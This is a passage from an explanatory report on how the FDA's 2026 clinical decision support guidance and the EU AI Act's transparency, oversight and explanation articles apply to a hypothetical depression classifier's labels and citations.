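The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets the criteria in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it published on January 6 and reissued on January 29. The guidance is not binding, and developers may satisfy the law in other ways. If software fails a criterion, the FDA can regulate it as a device, but the failure does not make the software illegal.

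The fourth criterion is the most relevant to citations. The FDA recommends that developers state the intended users and patients, list the inputs, and explain in plain language how they built and tested the software. It also recommends that the output show the professional what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data. In one example that passes, software for kidney disease describes how the patient's information matches the criteria in a practice guideline, which is similar to pairing evidence from a case with a passage that states a criterion.

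The rule clearly calls for support, and it also touches on causal influence. In an example about follow-up after a mammogram, the software fails partly because the professional can't learn the "key variables that influenced the recommendations". A printout that listed Nora's fatigue when the interviewer's questions had produced the label would not meet that standard. However, the guidance doesn't call for developers to prove influence by deleting or editing inputs. It mentions only that some may need usability tests, which would show whether professionals understand the explanation, not whether it is true.

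One of the failing examples is software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies, but doesn't provide the full studies or identify the ones that best match the patient. By the same reasoning, a classifier that quotes a line from DSM-5 without giving access to the full criteria may not provide enough information for an independent review.

Good citations wouldn't be enough to keep many classifiers outside device regulation:

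- **A single label.** The FDA treats a specific diagnostic output as failing the third criterion. It doesn't intend to enforce the rules where only one option is clinically appropriate, but Nora's night shift is a serious alternative. A list of possible explanations would be safer than "likely depressed".
- **Voice analysis.** Software that analyzes the sound of coughs or recited sentences to diagnose bronchitis fails the first criterion. A system that detects depression from the sound of someone's voice would probably fail it too.
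- **Urgent alerts.** The FDA considers that professionals have too little time to review the basis of a time-critical recommendation. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, explain that this now counts under the fourth criterion instead of the third. It would probably exclude an alarm for immediate suicide risk, whatever the alarm cites.
- **Patients as users.** Software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers meets the definition of a device. An app that showed Nora her own label and citations could not use the exemption.

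### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates systems by the risks they pose. It already applies in part and will take full effect in 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Four of the Act's articles set the duties most relevant to explanations.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires that people be told when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It would cover Nora's automated interviewer, but it doesn't require any reasons for a label. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Article 50 took effect on August 2, 2026 and that this summer's amendment did not delay it.

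Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for the organizations using them to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing these systems be able to understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (relying too much on a machine's suggestion) and override them. Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation from an organization that used a high-risk system to make a decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

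The start date depends on why a system counts as high-risk. The National Law Review reports that the amendment moved the date for stand-alone systems in listed areas, such as employment and education, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

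| Duty | Who must act | Who benefits | Start | What it requires of an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 50 | Mainly providers | People who interact with the system | August 2, 2026 | Nothing beyond disclosing the AI |
| Articles 13 and 14 | Providers, and organizations that use the system | Staff who use and oversee it | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for regulated products | Output that staff can interpret and override |
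| Article 86 | Organizations that make decisions with the system | People with a significant adverse decision | Unclear in practice | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

None of these articles requires a cited passage to have affected the label. Article 86 comes closest, since it requires an explanation of how a decision was made. But that decision is the clinic's or the employer's, so "the nurse referred you because the tool gave you a score of 10" might satisfy it without explaining how the tool produced that score.

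It is unclear when Article 86 takes effect, because it is outside the chapter that the amendment postponed but depends on that chapter's rules for which systems count as high-risk. The article covers only systems in the listed areas, so Nora could probably demand an explanation if her employer used the classifier to decide who works nights. She would not have that right under Article 86 if her clinic used the same classifier as a medical device and it was high-risk only for that reason.
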